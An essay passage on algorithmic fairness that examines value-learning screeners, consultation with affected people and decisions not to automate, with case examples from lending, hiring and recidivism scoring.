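A hypothetical version for hiring shows how this could help Ted, who wanted an unbiased screener but trained it on biased decisions. The machine starts by giving a 50% chance to each of two goals: copying the old recruiters, or choosing capable people regardless of race. It finds two applicants who differ only in a neighbourhood that signals race, and asks Ted whether to score them differently. Suppose people with the fair goal would say no 95% of the time, and people who wanted a copy would say no 20% of the time. When Ted says no, the probability of the fair goal rises to

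0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

Now suppose the employer knows about the gap and accepts it. When asked, this employer says yes, and the probability of the copying goal rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%. The machine has correctly learned what the employer wants and will discriminate with more confidence.

This follows from the design of these methods. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes a true reward that the designer "knows implicitly", and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the shared goal as "set by the human designer". Applicants' interests count only if the designer cares about them. The machine would need information from someone other than the employer to learn that the employer's goal was unfair.

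### Asking the people affected

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend developing predictive algorithms with the people the algorithms will probably affect. They suggest a rotating panel to investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions, perhaps as part of a new international regulator.

In Kusner and Loftus's example from practice, the statistician Kristian Lum invited people who had been through bail decisions to speak at academic conferences, which led to closer collaboration and a tutorial on pretrial detention in 2018. This may have taught researchers how a wrong prediction harms a defendant, but it didn't give defendants any control over a court's software. Kusner and Loftus don't describe a working system whose objective was changed by the people it assessed.

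Consultation can help a deployer that wants to do better. Applicants who pay their rent in cash could tell a lender what their credit files leave out, and patients could tell a hospital why they miss appointments. But a deployer that already knows about the harm and accepts it can listen and change nothing. Most public comments on the 2026 credit rule opposed it, and the CFPB adopted it anyway. To change such a deployer's objective, the people affected would need a veto or a legal claim.

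### Deciding not to automate

Kusner and Loftus also argue that some decisions shouldn't be automated. One warning sign, they say, is that ethnic origin affects nearly every piece of information a model would use. Another is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. For example, a more accurate predictive policing model wouldn't resolve most of the ethical objections to how police treat a neighbourhood.

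The evidence that organizations abandon software is better than the evidence that they share control over it. Amazon scrapped its recruiting tool, Oregon withdrew its tool for screening families, and the Dutch probation service suspended OXREC, which it plans to bring back. All three acted after problems emerged in software they had already developed or used.

Abandoning the software also returns the decision to people, such as Amazon's recruiters, who may be no fairer. The organization still has to decide what it wants and check whether its staff are achieving it.

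### What was possible, and who had a reason to do it

| Case | What could have changed | Did the deployer have a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care costs | Predict illness | Yes, if it wanted to find the sickest patients |
| Higher mortgage prices for equal risk | Stop charging according to who compares offers | No, because this would reduce profit |
| Thin credit files | Collect rent and utility records, then search for a fairer model | Only if the extra loans covered the cost |
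| Amazon's recruiting tool | Predict job performance, using imperfect ratings | Yes, if it wanted the most capable staff |
| COMPAS | Change the cut-off, or respond to high scores with supervision | Only if the court gave enough weight to needless detention |
| OXREC | Test the model without income and neighbourhood | Yes, because it had a legal duty to justify them |

**Lending.** None of these techniques would lead a profit-seeking lender to voluntarily stop charging some borrowers more than others who pose the same risk. Equalizing approval errors wouldn't help, because the borrowers who pay more already get loans. A regulator could require equal prices for equal risk, and the lender could easily comply. The lender does have a reason to improve the records of people with thin credit files, because it would gain good customers. But its competitors would share the benefit, so even a well-meaning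 lender may do too little.

Amazon had a reason to change the label used to train its hiring tool but no clearly better label to use, so abandoning the tool was sensible. A system designed to check its objective with Amazon's managers might have revealed the problem sooner, provided they answered as they say they would. The public evidence on Workday is still too limited to support a conclusion.

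**Recidivism.** No technique could have given Broward County a complete record of crime. The county could still have changed how it used the score, but judges are under more pressure to avoid releasing people who will reoffend than to avoid jailing people who won't. Everyone can see when a released person commits another crime, but nobody can prove that a jailed person would have stayed out of trouble. People jailed unnecessarily also have no say in the score's cut-off.
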